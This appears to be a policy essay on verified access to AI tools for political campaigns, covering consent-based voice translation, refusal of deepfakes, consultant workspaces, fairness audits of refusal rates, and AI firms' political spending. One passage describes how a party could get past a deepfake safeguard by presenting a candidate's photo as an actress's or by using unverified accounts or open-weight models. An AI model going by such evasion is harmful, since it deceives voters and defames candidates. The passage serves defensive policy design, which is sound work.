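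The code matters because FEC numbers are public, so anyone could copy one into an application. The milder form of suspension is based on a security requirement that Biometric Update describes in *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members of OpenAI's programme who do not meet it keep only standard access to ChatGPT. A similar penalty would let a provider act against a party in October without taking away the software the party uses to schedule volunteers.

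Keeping both parties' drafts would also make a provider a target for hackers, because the drafts would reveal unreleased attacks and much of each party's strategy. The provider should encrypt its records, let only a few investigators open them, and delete them once the complaint period ends.

### A challenger's translated video

Suppose a first-time candidate for Congress wants her three-minute stump speech in Spanish, in her own voice and with lip movements that match the new words. Her treasurer applies with the committee's FEC number and enters the code that the provider sends. The campaign manager shows his ID and becomes the responsible person. The candidate then passes a live check that her face and voice match those in the speech. She agrees to Spanish translations of her own speeches until election day.

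The software produces the video with a notice in Spanish that AI has translated her voice. A fluent speaker on her staff checks it before the campaign manager approves it. This check matters because a mistranslation would make the candidate promise something in her own voice that she never promised. The provider stores the English original and both transcripts, so if an opponent accuses her of telling Spanish speakers something different, she can show that she did not.

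A two-day wait for a decision, the target for Anthropic's lowest tier, would be tolerable for most of the campaign, but two weeks would be too long for anyone who applied in late October. A provider could open applications months ahead and promise a decision within a day near the vote, though that would require more staff.

### A party's deepfake of the opponent

Her opponent's party, which the provider has also verified, then asks for a realistic video of her telling donors that she plans to close a rural hospital. The party's registration is genuine, its responsible person is a senior official, and it offers to put a large label on the video. The provider should still refuse, as it would refuse any customer, verified or not, because the party invented the statement and the candidate has not consented. On the same terms as any other customer, the party could ask for a cartoon of her locking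 the hospital's doors.

A less candid party might upload the candidate's photograph and describe her as an actress. If the software failed to recognise her, the provider would make the video. When the candidate complains and sends the finished ad, an investigator can match it to the stored file and ask a named official to identify the supposed actress. With an ordinary account, the investigator might trace the video only to a freelancer. The party could still avoid this scrutiny by using an unverified account or an open-weight model. Verified access therefore mainly benefits honest campaigns and is only a modest defence against dishonest ones.

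### Who counts as a campaign

Consultants are the most common difficulty because one person may work for several candidates at once. When OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations in April 2025, each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*. A consultant would need almost a year to verify five clients this way. Google handles agencies better in Virginia by having them complete a form for each account that will run political ads, according to its *Political ads self-certification in Virginia, USA*.

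It would be better for each campaign to verify itself and then authorise its consultant to work in a separate workspace. If one client orders a deceptive ad, the provider can suspend that client's extra functions without punishing the consultant's other clients. It should suspend the consultant too if he hid the ad's purpose. Anthropic's cyber programme suggests another safeguard. Under its managed-service approval, a firm that does security work for others must have its own staff operate the model and review the results, and its customers never prompt the model. A media firm that worked the same way couldn't plausibly blame a client for typing the request.

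Outside groups can pass a registration check even when much about their finances is unclear. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded by AI executives and investors, routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Google's tax-number route would also admit nonprofits that don't register as political committees. A provider can require a named person and a truthful sponsor line, but it can't close gaps in campaign finance law. The verification scheme would offer these groups less than it offers campaigns anyway, since coordination rules make it hard for them to get a candidate's consent.

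An incumbent may have a government account as well as a campaign. Anthropic can sign contracts with certain government customers that adjust its restrictions to their public mission. A governor's office might have such a contract while her challenger has only a standard subscription. If the office made a video in October of the governor touring flood defences, it could be public information or a taxpayer-funded election ad. The safest rule is never to extend permissions for official work to electoral material, even when the same politician appears in both. Anthropic's cyber programme already works roughly like this, because approval for one organisation doesn't cover another run by the same customer.

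Verification rules could put new parties at a disadvantage. Anthropic requires a small security firm without recognised credentials to have a business registration at least a year old to enter its middle tier. That makes sense for a firm that will attack computer systems, but under the same rule, a party formed in spring to contest an autumn election would lack tools that established parties had. Anthropic also gives some applicants a lower tier while it reviews the rest of their application, and a provider could do the same for a party whose registration is pending.

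Some governments use party registration to repress the opposition. If a government can strike an opposition party from the register, a provider that relies on the register lets that government decide who gets the tools. Retaining records would also be dangerous, because a court could demand the names of everyone who had worked on a video mocking the president. Google's *Political content* sets advertising requirements country by country, and an AI company would need to be at least as flexible. It could accept other evidence that a party exists, store less, and keep what it stores outside the country, but it shouldn't collect records where it can't protect them.

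The challenger's translation suggests a way to avoid much of this problem. Her right to use her own voice doesn't depend on her party or any official register. A live check against her ID shows that she is the person in the recording, and a banned opposition leader could pass the same check. A provider could therefore offer consent-based cloning to anyone who passes, and require registration only for functions that depend on acting for a campaign, such as letting several staff members use the candidate's voice.

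### Fairness between parties

Republicans and their allies made about four-fifths of the known AI ads of 2026, so any effective limit on such ads would have restricted their side more, unless the ads it covered came disproportionately from Democrats. Whether that would have been unfair depends on what should be equal for both parties.

The least demanding standard is equal wording, where the policy names no party and exempts none. Every company should meet it, but a neutrally worded rule can still restrict one party more than another, as California's AB 2839 would have restricted whichever party made more attacks. Staff and software can also apply the same wording unequally.

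Equal outcomes would require the company to refuse the same share of each party's requests. Suppose one party submits 100 requests, of which 40 are deceptive, and the other submits 20, of which 2 are deceptive. A perfect reviewer would refuse 40 percent of the first party's requests and 10 percent of the second's. Bringing both rates to 10 percent would mean approving 30 deceptive ads, and bringing both to 40 percent would mean refusing six honest ones. Equalizing the rates would therefore harm voters or honest campaigns, and a party could improve its treatment by submitting more deceptive requests.

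Equal error rates are a better standard. Honest requests should face the same risk of refusal whichever party sends them, and deceptive requests should have the same chance of being approved. The number of ads wrongly refused could still differ between parties. If a reviewer wrongly refused 5 percent of honest ads, and all the ads known by October had been honest, Republicans would have had about nine refused and Democrats about one. Republicans would understandably notice the difference, even though each ad had faced the same risk.

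A company could measure its error rates with pairs of requests that differ only in the names and parties, such as a cartoon of a Republican senator asleep on a pile of money and the same cartoon of a Democrat. There are too few real ads to use instead, since only about 26 of those known by October were Democratic. To tell a 5 percent error rate from a 10 percent one at the usual statistical standards, a tester would need roughly 430 honest requests for each party, or probably fewer with well-matched pairs. People from both parties should agree beforehand which requests are honest, because a biased definition of honesty would hide a reviewer's bias.

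Verification would make partisan bias in refusals easier to monitor in real use, because the provider would know each verified account's party and could publish refusal rates by party, with the reasons. But it could also bias reviewers if they knew whose request they were judging. The staff who check registrations should therefore be separate from those who review content, and reviewers should not see the account's name. Reviewers will often guess the party from the ad, but they won't know whether the request came from the national committee or a student.

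### AI companies' own political spending

A company can treat Republicans and Democrats evenly and still have a stake in who wins. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle. Most of the money came through two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Both networks have a separate arm for each party.

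| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in OpenAI | Leading the Future | $25 million each |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman, his wife | Leading the Future | $12.5 million each by the end of March 2026 |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, the nonprofit tied to Public First | $40 million |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Public First | $1 million |
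| Meta | Its own political committees | $110 million committed |

The Brockmans' figures come from federal filings in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, and Amodei's come from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). According to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), Meta's total combines $45 million for a committee that fights state AI bills with $65 million for two committees, one supporting Republicans and the other Democrats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI developers and key individuals at over $180 million. That is far more than the $79 million spent on races, probably because it counts donations rather than spending and includes gifts to nonprofits.

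Anthropic (2026) stated that neither of its two donations to Public First Action could be used to influence the election of any candidate. This restriction matters, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) points out that the group also supports two committees that give to candidates, and that groups of its type may run ads on political issues. If Anthropic pays for the group's educational work, other donors' money can go to elections. That money was substantial, since the group had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, before Anthropic's second donation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's separate federal committee is more conventional. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that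 it relies on voluntary gifts from employees, capped at $5,000 a year each, and will donate to both parties.

Alex Bores's run for Congress shows how the conflict could arise. Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote a state AI safety law, ran in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th district. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost in June. If ChatGPT had refused to make an image for his campaign, Bores could have complained that OpenAI's president had helped pay for the attacks on him, even if OpenAI had applied its rule correctly. If Claude had refused to write a script for an opponent, that opponent could have made a similar complaint about Anthropic. No published evidence shows that either company bent its rules for a candidate, but outsiders have almost no data they could use to check.

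The spending had little success. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, its largest bet on a competitive general election, and she lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the two industries' combined money in competitive races backed losing candidates. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. But a company has the same conflict of interest whether its candidate wins or loses, and after a loss it may have to deal with a new legislator whom its executives tried to defeat.

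An audit that compared only Republicans with Democrats would miss this problem, because each network funds candidates from both parties. Auditors should therefore also pair requests from candidates who want stricter AI laws with requests from candidates who oppose such laws, and requests from candidates a company's donors supported with requests from candidates those donors opposed.

Verified access would give AI companies more power over campaigns. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber programmes let each company withdraw access at its sole discretion, which is reasonable when the danger is an attack on a power grid. In a campaign scheme, the same clause would let a company with millions of dollars behind one side of an argument cut off a candidate on the other side without giving a reason. A provider that withdraws access should have to state which rule the campaign broke and show the evidence.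 Someone outside the company should hear urgent appeals within a day or two, and executives who have donated to a race should have no part in decisions about its candidates.
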